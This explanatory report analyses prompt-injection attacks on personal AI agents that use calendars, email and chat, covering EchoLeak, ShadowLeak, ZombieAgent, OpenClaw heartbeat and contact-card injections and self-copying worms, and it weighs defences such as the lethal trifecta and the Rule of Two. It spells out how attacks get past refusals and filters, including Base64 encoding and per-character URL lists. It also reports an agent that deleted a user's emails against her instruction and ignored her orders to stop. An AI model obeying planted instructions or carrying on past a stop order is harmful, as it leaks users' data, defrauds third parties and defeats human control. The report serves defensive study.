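An agent that can write to a calendar can move and delete entries, answer invitations and invite other people. Moving a meeting with eight guests changes eight other calendars, and accepting an invitation leads the organiser to expect the user. The guests have little reason to question a change that comes from the user's account.

Nassi and colleagues made Gemini delete a random event from a user's calendar, and also made it add events. They rated the impact as minor because a user can easily reschedule a deleted meeting. But the user has to notice the deletion first, and the empty slot looks like free time, so they may learn of it only when someone calls to ask where they are. The rating also covers only harm to the user, not to other attendees who may have travelled to the meeting.

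An agent can cause this kind of harm without an attacker. If a user asks it to "clear Friday afternoon", it may cancel a meeting that took weeks to arrange when the user only wanted to move a few reminders.

### How invitations get in

Google Calendar can add invitations automatically from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user has responded by email. With the first setting, anyone who knows the user's email address can put text in the calendar. Nassi and colleagues argue that most people probably keep the default. Google warns that the known-senders setting may reveal to senders that they aren't in the user's contacts, which could discourage people from choosing it. That setting also wouldn't stop invitations from a colleague, a spouse or a former friend.

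An invitation for Thursday comes up whenever the user asks about Thursday, whereas an old email sinks below newer ones. According to *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), an analysis of this and similar attacks, the planted instructions can take effect each time the user asks about events, though not reliably. Nassi and colleagues call theirs a "1/2-click" attack because the user has to ask the assistant a question, but it is one people ask several times a day.

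### Fourteen attack scenarios

The study covers 14 scenarios involving Gemini's web and mobile apps and Google Assistant. Google had already put some barriers between Gemini's tools. A central model, the orchestrator, planned the work and assigned each task to a specialised agent, such as one for the calendar or one for smart-home devices. Each agent had a private context, and only the orchestrator could start another agent.

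The researchers got around these barriers and opened the windows in a user's home:

1. The attacker sends an invitation with instructions in its title.
2. The user asks about upcoming events. The calendar agent returns the list, including the title, to the orchestrator.
3. The instructions direct the orchestrator to wait until the user says something like "thanks".
4. The user thanks the assistant, and the orchestrator tells the smart-home agent to open the windows.

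The private contexts didn't stop the attack, because the calendar agent's legitimate output contained the attacker's text. The researchers also used the technique to turn on a boiler and start a Zoom call that streamed video of the user. They took the disinformation attack from an earlier blog post, and they say attackers could build a worm that spreads through the user's email contacts, though they didn't demonstrate one.

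To rate each risk, they combined its impact with its likelihood. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks. Most of the attacks scored 3 for equipment, 2 for expertise, 3 for opportunity, 2 for the knowledge required, 3 for preparation time and 2 for user interaction:

(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) ÷ 6 = 2.5

A score of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely". The researchers then estimated how far a set of defences would reduce each risk.

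| Risk | Scenarios | Risk with the proposed defences |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Streaming video of the user, opening windows, stealing emails, spreading a worm | Medium |
| Very high | Stealing meeting details, phishing | Medium |
| High | Abusive messages, turning on the boiler, switching lights, locating the user | Low |
| Medium | Spam, deleting or adding events, downloading a file to the phone | Very low |
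| Low | Disinformation saved in memory | Very low |

Ten of the 14 risks, or 71%, are high or worse, although the paper puts the share at 73%.

The reduced ratings depend on a small margin. With the defences in place, the researchers estimated a likelihood score of 7 ÷ 6, or about 1.17, just below the 1.2 at which an attack becomes "moderately likely". One more point on any of the six factors would raise the four critical risks from medium back to high. These scores are the researchers' judgements, not the results of attacks on a defended system.

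Google received the findings in February 2025. By late June it had added confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and classifiers that look for injections. The reduced ratings don't measure how well these fixes work, because the researchers assessed their own list of defences, which only partly overlaps with Google's. Gemini's underlying models have also changed several times since the tests.

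### Calendar attacks in 2026

In January 2026, the security company Miggo disclosed an attack that used a calendar invitation to steal data from the user's calendar. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* reports that instructions in the invitation's description led Gemini to summarise the user's private meetings in a new event. The attacker could see that event, while Gemini gave the user a harmless reply, such as that the time slot was free, according to Android Authority.

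This attack didn't require Gemini to open a web address or control another app, so stricter handling of addresses wouldn't have helped. Asking the user for confirmation might have helped, but creating events is so routine for a calendar assistant that confirming each one would be tiresome. Google has since added protections against this attack too.

*Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, published in February by the browser security company LayerX, describes a more serious flaw in add-ons that connect Claude's desktop app to other software. These extensions ran outside any sandbox, with full system privileges. If the user made a vague request such as "take care of it", a malicious calendar event could lead Claude to pass commands to an extension that ran them on the computer. LayerX gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. Anthropic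 declined to fix it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*.

"Zero-click" is an exaggeration, since the user has to ask for help first. But the request is vague enough that acting on the calendar's contents is roughly what the user asked for, which makes the attack harder for a model to detect. The severity score measures how bad a successful attack would be, not how often one would succeed.

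Google has blocked the demonstrated attacks on Gemini. The LayerX attack may be less likely to work now because newer Claude models are much better at resisting injections. But strangers can still send invitations that a calendar assistant has to read, so connecting a calendar to a tool that runs commands outside a sandbox leaves the model's judgement as the main protection.

### Sessions without a user

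A scheduled run is a session the agent starts by itself. In OpenClaw, a timer called the heartbeat starts one every 30 minutes by default. The runtime loads the agent's persistent state and gives the model an automatic prompt in place of a user's message. The model follows the instructions in a file called HEARTBEAT.md, which might include checking the inbox for anything urgent. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues note that the model processes the automatic prompt as it would a user's message, with the same tools available.

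The user sees much less of a scheduled run. The agent usually notifies the user only when a condition is met, such as a share price crossing a threshold. Nobody is present to answer a question or notice an odd step. The researchers' email attacks on memory also succeeded more often in scheduled runs.

ChatGPT's scheduled tasks can run up to once an hour on paid plans. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* also describes tasks that start when something happens in a connected app, such as a new message in Gmail. These can run up to 30 times an hour and 720 times a day. An attacker who targets a timed task has to wait for its next run, but can start a task that responds to every new email by sending one. Users can limit the trigger to particular senders or subjects. Filtering by sender is better because an attacker can copy a subject line.

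People can also share tasks by link. The recipient's copy runs with the recipient's permissions and connected apps, so a shared task carries some of the same risk as a skill from a stranger. It is easier to check than most skills because the link shows the full instructions before the recipient schedules the task.

### Turning one injection into many

*Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* (McCauley, Schulz and colleagues, February 2026) showed how an attacker could exploit the heartbeat. When a user asked OpenClaw to summarise a web page, text on the page led the agent to run a command that added instructions to HEARTBEAT.md. At every later heartbeat, the agent checked the researchers' server for new tasks and carried them out. OpenClaw didn't ask the user to approve any of this.

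As with a poisoned memory, the attacker needed only one successful write. The runtime then presented the attacker's instructions to the agent 48 times a day, and the attacker could change the tasks on the server at any time. The researchers used one of the runs to steal the user's stored access keys.

The number of runs before anyone notices is roughly

runs = time until discovery ÷ interval between runs

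If a task that runs every half hour is altered and nobody notices for a week, it runs 336 times, while a weekly task runs once. The weekly task is not necessarily safer, because the user has fewer chances to notice a problem and a single run may do the damage.

McCauley and colleagues recommend a rule from conventional computing called "write xor execute", under which a program may either change a section of memory or run it as code, but not both at once. An agent under this rule could follow its task file but not edit it without the user's approval. Wang and colleagues found that a similar approval rule for agent memory blocked most legitimate updates. This should be less of a problem for schedules, because people set up recurring tasks much less often than agents save facts, and are usually present when they do.

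A short, visible list of tasks also helps, because it is far easier to review than months of memories. ChatGPT has a page where users can inspect, edit and delete their scheduled tasks, and OpenAI limits Plus subscribers to five active tasks and Pro subscribers to 15. However, connecting a financial account may add a weekly finance update that the user never requested, so an unfamiliar task isn't always a sign of an attack.

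### From Monday's invitation to Friday's email

The following example is invented, but researchers have demonstrated similar steps separately. An agent emails the coming week's appointments to its user's partner every Friday, and a stranger wants a copy.

| Day | What happens | What the user could see | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | An invitation arrives. Its description contains an instruction to add a second address to the Friday email. | An unfamiliar event, if they open the calendar | A setting that keeps out invitations from unknown senders |
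| Tuesday | The user asks what is on this week. The agent reads the invitation and edits the recurring task. | A normal answer about the week; the edit appears only in the task list or an activity log | A rule that blocks changes to tasks after the agent has read outside content, or an approval that shows the old and new versions |
| Wednesday and Thursday | Nothing happens. | The extra address, if they open the task | A notice that the task has changed |
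| Friday | The scheduled run emails the appointments to both addresses. | A second recipient in the sent mail | A fixed list of recipients that the agent can't edit |

The best time to stop the attack is Tuesday, when the runtime can still connect the edit to the stranger's invitation. By Friday, the agent is following what looks like a standing instruction from the user. A filter that checks incoming content for injections would find nothing suspicious that day unless it also examined the task.

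An approval step on Friday might not help much either. OpenAI says that a scheduled task may pause for approval before it sends a message. But the user is expecting this email, so a request to approve "the weekly summary" would look normal unless it showed the new address prominently. If the user approves it without noticing the address, the same email goes out the following Friday, even if the user has deleted the original invitation.

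Some other defences that Nassi and colleagues propose also depend on someone being present, such as a countdown before an action with a button to cancel it. During a scheduled run, the countdown would probably finish before the user saw it. An undo button could remove the extra address from the task, but it couldn't retrieve an email that had already reached the stranger.

### Read-only research

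Always-on agents also look for work that the user hasn't scheduled. OpenAI's dots can review connected apps between conversations and suggest what to do next. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking*, reports that this unprompted research is read-only. Scheduled checks are a separate feature, so the same limit may not apply to them. Keverenge notes that a dot can also complete some next steps by itself. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes custom rules for what a dot may do.

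A properly enforced read-only limit would rule out several of the attacks described above. During the research, a malicious invitation couldn't make the agent delete a meeting, accept an appointment or create an event containing private details. The limit would hold even if the injection fooled the model, because the runtime wouldn't give it any tools for making those changes.

An agent with read-only access is still exposed to whatever strangers have sent. If it saves its findings, an attacker's text may enter a later session that has write access. That text may also influence what the agent recommends. For instance, an invitation could claim that a supplier has moved a meeting, and the agent could then suggest cancelling the original. If the user approves, the agent cancels the meeting with ordinary permissions, without having broken the read-only rule.

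Read-only access may not prevent leaks either, because opening a web page is a read operation and the page's address can contain private data, as in the Trail of Bits demonstration. To prevent this, an agent doing background research would also have to be barred from opening arbitrary addresses. It could still review the calendar and inbox, but it couldn't follow a link in an invitation to check whether the event was real.

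## Email and messaging

Letting an agent read a user's email carries different risks from letting it send email in the user's name. The best-documented email leaks of 2025 and 2026 did not require the agent to have permission to send email.

### Mail from strangers

Email lets an attacker send instructions straight to the inbox, whereas instructions planted on a web page can work only if the agent visits the page. Ordinary filters may let such an email through because they mainly detect malware, known scams and bulk mail, and a prompt injection can be a few polite paragraphs of plain text.

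The user's part in the attack can be an ordinary request. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, sends OpenClaw an email made to look like it came from a security team. The user then asks the agent to check the five latest emails and reply.

An attack email can also take effect long after it arrives. Many assistants search the user's old email by similarity, much as agents search their memories. A sender who guesses what the user will ask about, such as a tax return or a project deadline, can write an email that matches the user's question.

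### Password resets and sign-in codes

Most websites accept control of an email address as proof of identity, so an agent that can read the inbox can help an attacker into accounts the user never connected to it:

1. The attacker enters the user's email address on a shop's sign-in page and clicks "forgot password".
2. The shop emails a reset link to the user.
3. An injected instruction leads the agent to find that email and pass on the link.
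4. The attacker opens the link and chooses a new password.

The attacker doesn't need to know what is in the inbox, because the first step puts the valuable message there.

*SearchLeak* (2026), a report by the security company Varonis on a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, demonstrates the third step. Copilot searched the victim's mail and put an email's subject line into a web address. In the published example, the subject line contained a six-digit security code, so an agent that could see only subject lines would have leaked it too. Varonis says this kind of access enables account takeover, although its example shows only the theft of the subject line.

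Sign-in codes usually expire within minutes, so an agent that reads mail only when its user asks may be too slow for an attacker to get a code in time. A task that starts with every new email would probably be fast enough. Password reset links tend to last longer.

An authenticator app or a hardware key protects an account better than emailed codes, because the inbox doesn't contain the second factor. Codes sent by text message help less if the agent can also read texts, as Muse's Mac app can with permission. People can also set the recovery address for their bank and main email accounts to a second mailbox that the agent can't open. They would then have the minor inconvenience of fetching an occasional code themselves.

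### EchoLeak and ShadowLeak

Researchers at Aim Security found the first well-documented leak of this kind in January 2025 and published it that June under the name EchoLeak. An attacker sent one email to someone who used Microsoft 365 Copilot. When the user later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. It then followed the email's instructions and put private information into the web address of an image in its answer.

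Microsoft had several defences against this. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, explain how the attack got past them.

| Obstacle | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|
| A classifier looked for injected instructions | The email read like a request to its human recipient |
| A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers | The filter missed a less common way of writing links |
| The user would have to click a link | The answer contained an image, which the browser loaded automatically |
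| The browser loaded images only from approved sites | An approved Microsoft Teams service fetched the attacker's address on the browser's behalf |

The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the user would have seen at most a broken image. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and reported no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first known case of someone "weaponizing" a prompt injection to steal data from a production system, which is strong wording for an attack that only researchers are known to have carried out.

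Copilot's leak passed through the user's browser, where a company's security software had a chance of noticing it. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a leak that bypassed the browser. It targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research mode, which spends up to half an hour gathering material for a report. In the test, the user had connected Gmail and asked for research on the day's emails. Hidden instructions in one email directed the agent to find an employee's name and address in another, then open a URL containing both. OpenAI's servers made that request, so nothing unusual happened on the user's computer or network.

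The attack took the researchers several attempts. The agent recognised plain requests for personal data as malicious and refused them. When the email told it to keep retrying, it sometimes opened the address but left out the personal details. The researchers then told the agent to encode the details in Base64, a standard way of rewriting data as letters, digits and a few symbols, and presented this as a security measure. Base64 provides no security because anyone can easily reverse it, but the agent accepted the explanation. Radware reports that this version succeeded every time in repeated tests.

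### Fixes and the attacks that followed

Radware reported ShadowLeak on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. After the fix, ChatGPT would open a web address only exactly as given, with nothing added to the end. Claude's web-fetching tool follows a similar rule.

In late September, Radware reported a way around this. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes an email that contains a long list of ready-made addresses, one for each character in each position. The agent spells out the stolen text by opening the right addresses in turn, and never has to change one. For text of up to b characters, ignoring spaces, the attacker needs

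26 × b + 10 × b = 36 × b

addresses. A name of ten letters and digits would take 360. A six-digit sign-in code contains only digits, so 60 addresses would be enough, and the agent would open six of them.

Radware also made the attack persistent. OpenAI had stopped ChatGPT from using its memory in a chat that had already used connected apps, but ChatGPT could still use memory first and connected apps afterward. Radware used a shared file to plant a rule in memory for ChatGPT to read the attacker's email before answering each of the user's messages.

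OpenAI fixed these flaws on 16 December 2025, 81 days after the first report. According to Particle News, ChatGPT now opens a link from an email only if the link appears in a well-known public index or the user supplied it directly. This rule is much stronger because an attacker's new addresses shouldn't be in the index. It probably also blocks some useful links, such as a private page for changing a hotel booking, until the user pastes them in.

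In June 2026, Varonis published SearchLeak, a successor to EchoLeak in Copilot that Microsoft had already patched. The victim had to click a link, but it led to a genuine Microsoft address, with the attacker's instructions in the search query. As in EchoLeak, Copilot's answer contained an image. The browser loaded it before Microsoft's filter could make it harmless, because the filter acted only once the answer was complete. Bing's image search, an approved service, then fetched the attacker's address. EchoLeak had used Teams for this step.

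*ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, a news article about ZombieAgent, compares such fixes to redesigning a highway guardrail after a small car hits it, without considering larger vehicles. The comparison fits the earlier patches better than OpenAI's December patch, which blocks a whole class of addresses.

The models have improved as well. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company uses to find weaknesses before release. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol against it, and The Hacker News (2026) reported that the model failed one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a benchmark of direct prompt injections. The ratio doesn't give either model's failure rate, and results on direct injections may not predict how a model handles hidden text in an email. Still, plain requests failed in ShadowLeak's early stages, which suggests that attackers needed more elaborate prompts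 even against the 2025 models.

### Chat apps as a control line

An agent usually receives an email as material to work on, but a chat message can be an instruction. According to *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026), OpenClaw's gateway passes chat requests to the model and returns the results to the same chat. A user who is away from home can therefore run a program on their home computer by sending a message. In *Taming OpenClaw*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that this close link between instant messaging and powerful tools greatly expands the attack surface.

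The gateway has to check who sent each message before the model acts on it, for example by using an allowlist of accepted senders. A stranger who gets past this check can ask for the owner's files directly, without a prompt injection. Even a model that resists injections well may comply, because the request appears to come from its owner and it is supposed to do what its owner asks.

An allowlist is only as reliable as the identifier it checks. Chat services generally give each account a permanent ID and a display name that the holder can change at any time. If an allowlist accepts anyone called "Maria Lund", a stranger can take that name and start giving the agent orders. Unique usernames are safer, but on some services another person can register a name after its first holder gives it up. The gateway should therefore check the permanent ID. This is less convenient to set up, since few people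 know their own ID, and it won't help if a thief takes over the owner's chat account.

Group chats add a further complication because the runtime has to keep track of who wrote each message. An agent in a family group may receive its owner's request and a cousin's joke in the same conversation. If the agent takes requests from the whole group, every member can use some of the owner's access and may be able to obtain other members' secrets, as in Pirch and colleagues' tests.

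Errors of this kind occur in ordinary code, and OpenClaw has had many others. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) examines 180 security issues from the project's GitHub page and 162 Reddit posts by its users. The researchers counted 521 instances of software weaknesses in 59 classes.

### Contact cards and map pins

Even when the gateway identifies the owner correctly, it can present a stranger's words as the owner's. Imperva's *Compromise OpenClaw with Prompt Injections in Message Objects* shows how this happened with contact cards and shared locations.

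The attacker sends the user a contact card and encourages them to look the person up. The name on the card begins normally, continues with a long run of spaces and ends with an instruction to download and run a program. The chat app shows only the start of a long name, so the user does not see the instruction and forwards the card to the agent.

OpenClaw converted the contact card to text and inserted it into the user's message, with the name and number between angle brackets. But a contact name can also contain angle brackets. The attacker used one to end the card early, so the rest of the name looked like something the user had typed. OpenClaw marked text from web pages as untrusted, but it did not mark these cards.

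Imperva tested the idea with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model didn't follow an instruction hidden in an image, probably because its training had covered that well-known trick. It did follow the same kind of instruction in a contact name, in a vCard (a standard file format for contacts) and in the label of a map location. The program it ran only created an empty file, but an attacker could have chosen a more harmful program. Imperva doesn't give a success rate, so its tests show that the attack can work but not how often.

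OpenClaw fixed the problem in version 2026.4.23 by moving contact names, vCard fields and location labels out of the user's message and into a separate block of data marked as untrusted. The text no longer appears to be part of the user's message, but the model still reads it and has to decline the instruction. Imperva saw similar patterns in other, unnamed assistants and points out that no common standard governs how assistants should turn objects such as contacts and locations into text for a model.

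### Writing in the user's name

People often check the sender's address before trusting an unusual request. That check fails when an agent sends the message from the user's real account. The recipient's mail provider also finds nothing wrong, since the message did come from that account. An agent that can read the user's past email can make the request more convincing by replying in an existing thread, mentioning a real invoice and copying the user's usual tone.

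The Hacker News reports that the scenarios used to test GPT-Red's attacks included fraudulent payment instructions and forwarding secret keys. In everyday email, the payment attack might be a message telling a customer that the bank details have changed. A customer who pays into the new account loses the money, despite never having installed an agent or agreed to its risks. Messages like this can also damage friendships and professional standing.

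The ability to send messages also lets an agent finish a job. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) describes an agent that arranged for a cleaner to collect the clothes of Bret Greenstein, an executive at a consulting firm. The agent agreed a time by email, watched the doorbell camera for the pickup and told him when the clothes had been collected. With read-only permission, it could have done little more than find the cleaner's address. But Greenstein said he wasn't sure he would let an agent answer customer feedback while he slept.

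### Messages that spread themselves

An agent that reads and sends email can spread an attack to other agents. The attacker sends it an email with an instruction to copy the whole message into any reply. If the person who receives the reply also uses an agent, that agent reads the copy and may do the same. Security researchers call this kind of attack a worm, the term for older programs that copy themselves from computer to computer.

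CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade-press report on OpenAI's findings, describes the simplest example the company has published. A user asks an agent to answer an email from a personal trainer's assistant and book the next session. The email contains hidden text that asks for replies to be in Spanish and to include the whole email at the end, supposedly to help a scheduling system. The agent complies, so its reply contains the same hidden text. Nothing in the request looks dangerous, and many email programs quote the previous message anyway.

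Cohen, Bitton and Nassi had shown the same principle in 2024 with a test worm called Morris II. They built email assistants using 2,000 publicly released messages from 20 Enron employees. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises an updated version of the study. The worm copied itself into new emails and added private information from each victim's context. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. Over a chain of 20 assistants, the combined success rate for copying the worm and stealing data stayed near 100% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. If each step in the Gemini chain was equally reliable, the success rate per step was about 98% (0.64^(1/20) ≈ 0.978).

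A worm keeps growing only if each compromised agent compromises more than one other on average. With m for the number of messages an agent sends before someone stops it, a for the share of recipients who use a vulnerable agent and s for the chance that a message to such a recipient works, that average is roughly

R = m × a × s

With s at 0.2, from the Morris II test, and an assumed 20 messages, R is 0.4 if one recipient in ten has a vulnerable agent, and the outbreak dies out. If half of them do, R is 2, and ten rounds of spreading could produce about 1,000 new cases from one. The estimate ignores shared contacts, which would slow the spread. Miessler made a similar point about adoption in August 2026, predicting in *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm* that the danger would rise as more people connected AI to their email and texts.

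Researchers have since tested other ways for worms to spread. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes an attack that spreads between OpenClaw agents and persists on each one after the original message leaves the context. The paper describes earlier worms as confined to a single hop. The 20-step Morris II test contradicts that, although persistence is a real difference. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) examines spread between different agent platforms, also in a controlled setting. En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026) reports a worm that travels through Word documents. Microsoft was given 144 days to work on the problem before the report was published in July.

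OpenAI's own examples came from training GPT-5.6 to resist attacks in June 2026, when the company gave an automated attacker the added goal of making an injection copy itself. The attacker found the email example and another that copied itself into a file, both against the small model GPT-5.4-mini. In a third, against GPT-5.5, a series of Slack messages led the agent to forward the attack. OpenAI disclosed the results on 25 September. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that the company saw no effects outside simulated tools. OpenAI now trains future models to resist self-copying injections.

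*OpenAI 上线新站披露多起智能体失控事件* (杨, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers said they published the finding because this type of injection was new, not because it had caused a real incident. Morris II makes the claim of novelty doubtful. The other studies likewise involved no real incidents, only demonstrations by researchers.

A worm can spread even if the agent isn't allowed to send email. In Radware's ZombieAgent attack, ChatGPT collected addresses from the user's inbox and leaked them to the attacker's server, which then emailed the same attack to each address. Because the messages came from the attacker rather than the user, recipients had less reason to trust them, but their agents might still have read them.

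### Summer Yue's inbox

The best-known accident with an email agent happened without an attacker. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, asked an OpenClaw agent to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she told it to. According to Goldman, the agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox.

The real inbox was much larger. According to Yue, quoted in Willison (2026), its size triggered compaction, and the summary that replaced the earlier conversation left out her instruction to wait. The agent then began deleting messages in bulk. Yue's screenshot shows her asking at 6:00 pm what it is doing, then sending three orders to stop by 6:03. The agent carried on, and she couldn't halt it from her phone. In her words, she "had to RUN to my Mac mini". IBTimes UK reports that it stopped only when she killed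 all the processes on the machine.

Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, reports that Yue lost more than 200 emails. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete them. One of the agent's notes in the screenshot refers to moving mail to the trash, so Yue may have been able to recover some of it.

Compaction is also only Yue's diagnosis, though a plausible one. Windows Central reported that she told another user she had already removed every instruction to "be proactive" she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed something.

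Yue's precautions were sensible, though she called the incident a "rookie mistake". She tested the agent first and gave it a clear instruction. But the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so the test couldn't expose the problem. Her instruction was also only text in the conversation, which the runtime could drop when summarising.

The orders to stop had a similar weakness, since they went through the same chat as any other request. A stop command is more dependable if the gateway detects it and ends the run without waiting for the model to respond. The agent later wrote an apology and said it wouldn't happen again, but a chat message doesn't change its permissions. Yue had asked only for suggestions, which the agent could have made without permission to delete.

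### Reading, drafting and sending

Users can limit an agent to reading mail, let it prepare drafts as well, or let it send them itself. The table assumes that the runtime enforces each limit and that permission to delete is separate.

| Access | What it prevents | What can still go wrong | Work left to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Sending, deleting and altering mail | Leaks through web addresses or images; stolen sign-in codes; misleading summaries | Writing and sending every reply |
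| Draft-only | Sending a message the user hasn't released | The same leaks; a harmful draft that the user sends without noticing | Checking and sending every draft |
| Full sending | No email misuse by itself | Fraud in the user's name; mail to the wrong person; self-spreading messages | Reviewing sent mail and dealing with mistakes |

EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and SearchLeak would all have worked with read-only access, so a read-only agent still needs limits on which web addresses it opens and which images its answers can load.

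Draft-only access suits messages where tone or timing matters. Breeanna Whitehead, a consultant who builds AI systems for executives, told Goldman about a client who wanted to automate all their messages to investors. The agent wrote good drafts but couldn't tell when an investor was losing interest, so a person decided whether to send each one. Similarly, Egbon (2026) recommends inbox access in *Claude Can Help Manage Your Email Inbox* but warns against letting Claude send messages without approval.

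Requiring the user to approve an agent's drafts before they are sent protects the user only if the approval screen shows every recipient and any hidden text in the quoted message, and the user checks both. Someone who has to approve 50 drafts a day will start to skim them.

Telling the agent not to send email isn't enough, for the same reason that Yue's instruction to wait wasn't. The safest arrangement is to keep the email credentials where the agent's shell can't reach them, in a separate program that can save drafts but has no command for sending them.

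Full permission to send makes most sense for routine, low-stakes exchanges, like the one with the cleaner, but errors add up even there. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that a system with 95% accuracy at each step "becomes chaotic" over 20 steps. If the errors were independent, it would complete all 20 correctly about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). A user could reduce the damage by letting the agent reply only to people already in a conversation and requiring it to draft messages to anyone new for the user's approval. That would stop the agent from emailing a thief's address directly, but not from sending a false payment notice to an existing customer.

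## How the capabilities multiply each other's risk

Few of these attacks on email agents used email alone. EchoLeak arrived as an email, took data that included internal documents, and sent that data out through the web address of an image. Someone who reviews an agent's permissions one at a time can miss this kind of risk, because each may look reasonable by itself.

### Three conditions for theft

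The best-known account of the problem comes from Simon Willison, a software developer who has collected dozens of such attacks. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that an attacker can steal data through an agent that combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate externally

These correspond to a store, an entry point and an outlet, and theft needs all three. An agent with no store has nothing worth taking, even if an injection succeeds. An attacker with no entry point can't tell the agent what to take. If there is no outlet, the agent may gather the data and even display it, but only the user sees it. Removing any one of the three therefore prevents theft, no matter how vulnerable the model is to injection.

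That is the argument's main advantage over filters. Willison is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, a rate he calls "very much a failing grade" in web security.

The first two conditions are hard to remove because a personal agent needs private data to be personal and has to read messages from outsiders to handle email. Developers therefore usually restrict how data can leave. Willison lists 14 earlier cases, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator in February 2025, and says that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, mostly by blocking the route the data took. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode also works by limiting outgoing requests.

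A vendor can do this only for its own product. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to agents, encourages people to combine tools from different makers, so one tool may supply the private data and another a way to send it out. A single tool can also meet all three conditions. Willison's example is GitHub's official connector, which could read public issues filed by anyone, access private code, and expose that code through the changes it proposed.

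The logic is sound, but it is hard to be sure that an outlet is closed. Cowork's network restrictions looked adequate until PromptArmor sent a file out through Anthropic's own storage service.

### Harm that needs no stolen data

An attacker can destroy a mailbox, send a false payment notice or make an unwanted purchase without stealing any private data. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, acknowledges that the trifecta covers only data theft and welcomes a broader rule that Meta had published two days earlier.

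Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections. Until then, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three shouldn't act without a person's approval or some other reliable check. The rule is named after a 2019 Chromium guideline that Willison had already compared to the trifecta. Under that guideline, code can combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

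"Change state" is the important addition because it covers actions that send no data out, such as deleting an email. Property B is also broader than the trifecta's private data because it includes sensitive systems. The table applies both tests to some familiar harms.

| Harm caused by an injection | Does the trifecta cover it? | Does the Rule of Two cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Forwarding private mail to a stranger | Yes | Yes |
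| Deleting the inbox | No, nothing leaves | Yes, the mailbox is sensitive and deletion changes it |
| Sending a customer false bank details | No, the message needs no secret | Yes, the agent sends it from the user's account |
| Buying something the user didn't want | No, the harm is the payment | Yes, the agent uses a payment account to spend money |
| Giving the user a misleading summary | No | No, the agent changes nothing |

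Meta gives the example of a hypothetical assistant called Email-Bot. It could remove A by reading mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends. It could remove B by working in a test environment with no real data. It could remove C by sending mail only to trusted recipients or after a person had checked the draft. Only the last version would be much use as a general email assistant. A test inbox has no real mail to answer, and an assistant that reads mail only from trusted senders would miss messages from new clients and delivery companies. That assistant would also still read an injection sent from a friend's hacked account.

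An agent can sometimes change configuration partway through a session. In Meta's example, it browses the open web without access to private systems, then disables communication before accessing them. The switch is one-way because if the agent turned communication back on, the web page's instructions would still be in its context, now alongside the private data.

Meta says the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes, and a design can still fail if the user confirms a warning without reading it. It also concedes that the rule is a poor fit for background work, because asking a person may be disruptive or ineffective. That is a serious gap for an agent that works while its user sleeps. Muse, which Meta launched ten months later, can read mail from strangers, hold private data and send messages. Under Meta's rule it therefore depends on reliable supervision, and NebuSec's researchers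 found a way to get data past Sentinel.

### Counting the paths

A simple count illustrates how quickly combinations build up. A path for theft consists of one entry point, one store and one outlet, so

paths = entry points × stores × outlets

The table adds capabilities one at a time and counts each at most once per role. It assumes that the agent can send email and that its browser is signed in to the user's accounts. Files and memory count as entry points and stores but not as outlets.

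| Capabilities | Entry points | Stores | Outlets | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Email and calendar | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| With a browser | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| With files | 4 | 4 | 3 | 48 |
| With memory | 5 | 5 | 3 | 75 |

An email agent and a separate calendar agent would have one path each, while one agent with both capabilities has eight. The six new paths mix the two capabilities. For instance, an invitation could lead the agent to search the mail archive and email what it finds. If each of the five capabilities belonged to a separate, unconnected agent, there would be only three paths in total, because files and memory have no outlet of their own.

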